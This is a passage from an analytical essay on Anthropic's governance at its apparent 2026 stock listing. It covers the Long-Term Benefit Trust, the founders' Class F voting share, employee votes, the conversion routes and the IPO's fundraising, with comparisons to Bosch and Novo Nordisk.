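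This last provision was the "failsafe". Anthropic said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but its announcement gave no figures. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts one threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares. Investors with just over a quarter of those votes could block this path, but the trustees could not. An alternative path required majorities of the founders' shares and the preferred shares.

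*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made an early and serious criticism of the failsafe. It argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The lawyers defended the provision as protection for shareholders against what the trustees might do. Both descriptions seem accurate. A new and untested body might make a serious mistake, and investors who had put in billions would want a remedy. But if investors can overrule the trust by acting together, it gives little protection against a plan that makes all of them richer.

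According to loops, the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 contained no such override. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any power to act without the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October, as a company must before selling shares to the American public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of common stock.

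| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, 49.9% in total | Full |
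| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

Anthropic's Class N shares give companies such as Google and Amazon a stake without votes, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which give its foundation control. An Anthropic Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

The co-founders hold their Class F share through the Founder LLC, which votes as a majority of them decides. The Information reported in September that Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the special class (*Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). Investors also lost the seat that Anthropic had created in 2023 for a director chosen by its newer investors, so that they would be represented on the board "into the future". Now that Anthropic is listed, Class F and Class A shareholders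 elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and Class F has the majority.

The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders decide most questions that the company must put to its shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these two powers do not add up to one large percentage. The prospectus states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

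### A majority that new shares cannot dilute

Bellbird's foundation lost its blocking power to dilution because it had a fixed number of votes. Anthropic's founders have a fixed percentage of the votes, so their single share gains votes whenever the company issues Class A shares.

If the Class A shares have *A* votes in total, the Class F share must have 50.1/49.9 × *A* votes, or about 1.004 × *A*, to hold 50.1% of the total. Suppose Bellbird had 1,000 ordinary shares and one such special share, which would start with 1,004 votes. If Bellbird then sold another 1,000 ordinary shares, the special share would have 2,008 votes and still hold 50.1% of the total. If it had a fixed 1,004 votes, it would drop to 33.4%.

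Novo Nordisk's foundation holds shares with ten times the votes of other shares, but it would lose its majority if its share of the capital fell to about a tenth. Anthropic's Class F share has no such limit. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and could give away 98% of them without losing a say in the controlling vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If all seven did so, they would have a majority of the votes with less than 0.2% of the company.

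Each founder has pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. With the usual dual-class shares, a founder who gives away shares also gives up votes. The Class F share removes this deterrent to giving, but it also lets the founders keep control after they have given up most of the financial stake that might otherwise discipline them.

### Who must agree to a conversion

Suppose a large software company offers to buy Anthropic in 2030 and wants to drop Anthropic's mission. The board and the shareholders would both have to approve the deal. The trust has chosen most of the board, and the founders have 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The trust's directors could block the deal if they all voted against it, and so could the founders. Similarly, a sale of Bosch would need the agreement of both its charity and its Industrietreuhand.

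Most of the other routes require the same two approvals, from the board and the shareholders: amending the charter, becoming a Nevada company, selling substantially all the assets, dissolving, and giving up PBC status. The founders alone could supply the shareholder vote for any of these, unless the charter sets a higher threshold, but they elect only three of the seven directors.

This is good protection, though it depends more on the directors than on the trustees. According to the prospectus, the Class T share has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. If the trust's four directors came to favour the 2030 bid, the trustees would have to replace them before the deal closed, which is why the right to advance notice matters. The trustees might hesitate, because directors of a PBC must also consider shareholders' financial interests and could sincerely believe the company should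 accept the price.

A formal right of consent would be safer, and accounts differ on whether the trust has one. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The company's 2023 announcement and the analysis by loops mention only a right to be notified. The newspaper may have meant the votes of the directors the trust elects, or a right of consent in one of the private agreements.

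Delaware law would probably give the trust its own vote on an amendment that removed Class T's special rights. But a merger might avoid that vote, as in the older Delaware disputes, unless the charter expressly covers mergers, as OpenAI's does. The published descriptions of Anthropic's structure are much stronger evidence of the trust's power over directors than of any right to block a merger, an asset sale, a move to another state or the loss of PBC status.

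The trust also has to keep its seats filled to have the board majority it is entitled to. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

### Founders and employees against the trust

The most direct way around the trust is to change its powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits the Class E shares, which have no financial value and, according to Popular AI, carry votes on specified protections. It also fits the view Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

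The 2023 failsafe let a very large majority of shareholders remove the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, that power has moved to people who work at the company, and outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves. That is an improvement for a mission lock, but the lock's strength now depends on how large a majority of employees the founders need and how independently those employees vote.

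OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023, which gives some reason for doubt. If Anthropic's trustees appointed four directors who decided to delay a profitable model and dismissed Dario Amodei for resisting, the other founders might side with him, and so might employees who trusted him or expected their shares to fall in value. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote, so they would not have to threaten and protest as OpenAI's staff did.

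Employees could also be a good check on the founders. Many understand the technology better than the trustees do, and they would be among the first to notice if the company stopped taking safety seriously. A founder who wanted to abolish the trust to make a sale easier would have to persuade people who may have joined because of the mission. The arrangement therefore protects better against a plan that only the founders want than against one that appeals to the whole company.

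### When the founders leave

Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September. Its report, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), says a co-founder can lose membership of the Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share ends once the number of remaining co-founders has been below three for 90 days. The draft also mentioned successors, so the founders may be able to extend the arrangement by replacing people who leave.

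Each remaining member gains power as the group shrinks. Four of the seven can now decide how to vote the share, but if only three were left, two could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. If the members cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A deadlock would therefore let the other shareholders decide, although the founders' own Class A shares would still count.

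After the Class F share ends, the second approval passes to the owners of the Class A shares. A bidder could buy a majority of those shares on the market and would then need only the board's approval. By then, directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, so an investor could replace only some of them each year, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. The trust would still elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, which would make the choice of trustees far more important than it is now.

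The Class T share has no expiry date, but the prospectus covers what would happen if it disappeared or passed to somebody not bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would leave Anthropic with little more protection than an ordinary PBC. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which is the usual answer to the objection that such structures are too rigid. The same flexibility could help a later generation convert the company, if that generation can also overrule the trust.

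### A record sale of shares without control

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a vote. It also warned that it might make decisions that conflicted with their financial interests.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). That was above its suggested range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The initial sale raised $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's June record of $75 billion. The shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

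The banks that managed the sale also used their option to buy more shares, which brought the public offering to about $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of that and Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares at the same price. Anthropic (2026) put the total at $119.5 billion before fees. The company sold about 8% of itself for that money, and neither the trust nor the founders lost any control.

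Anthropic's fundraising is strong evidence that a mission lock does not prevent a company from raising large sums, but weaker evidence that investors approve of the lock. Many successful technology companies now sell shares with few votes. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Investors who wanted a stake in a leading AI developer also had few alternatives, and they may have expected the trust never to do anything that would cost them much money.

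Anthropic did not ask investors to accept less profit. Class A and Class N shares carry ordinary rights to dividends and to whatever is left if the company is wound up, and the prospectus describes no cap like the one OpenAI once had. The special shares would receive nothing in that case. Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a new Public Benefit Fund for donations and possibly for people whom AI has harmed. Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the sale price. If the founders keep their pledges, another 7% or so of the company will go to charity, but no asset lock covers the rest.

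Unrestricted profits made the shares easier to sell, and Anthropic will probably need to sell more. Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The share sale would raise its cash to about $249 billion, less than a third of those commitments. Revenue will pay for part of the difference. For the rest, Anthropic will depend on lenders and investors who have no control over the board but can refuse to provide money, and on suppliers such as Nvidia that now own some of its shares.

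### Trustees compared with an enterprise foundation

Critics of the structure have opposite complaints. Some cited by Kahn appear concerned for public shareholders, who have little say over strategy. Mowshowitz worries that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it, which supports his concern. Both complaints can be right, because the 2026 changes gave most of the new power to the founders.

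The founders' defenders can point out that the company has passed up revenue. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the draft prospectus says it decided against building image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. These choices suggest that the present leaders take the mission seriously, but they are little evidence of whether the trust works, since it did not have to overrule anyone. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance so far, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees.

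The trust resembles Bosch's Industrietreuhand more than it does the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Like the partners at Bosch, the trustees have power over a company and would earn nothing from selling it. But Anthropic's profits belong mainly to investors, whereas most of Bosch's belong to a charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, receives large dividends, so it can pay for its own staff and advisers, and it loses money if the company does badly.

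Anthropic's trustees have no comparable income. An agreement lets them request information and resources from the company, but the company may refuse if the expense is clearly unreasonable or if it has to protect customers' secrets. That may work well while the two sides get along, but in a dispute the trustees would be asking the company to pay for an investigation of itself. They also cannot halt the release of a model, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Frazier had not seen anything in the prospectus that clearly required Anthropic's executives to leave release decisions to the board.

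No public authority supervises the trust the way the Danish Business Authority supervises foundations. Morley and his colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Both would have good reason to sue if the trustees became too strict, but less reason if the trustees became too lax, since they might be profiting from it.

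The listing also allows shareholders with $2 million of shares to sue over the directors' duty to balance interests. When Anthropic was private and worth $965 billion, Delaware law required a 2% stake, which would have cost about $19 billion. At the November price, a campaign group could qualify with about 24,100 shares. It would still have to prove that the directors had failed to balance those interests or had balanced them improperly, which could be difficult if the board had kept good minutes.
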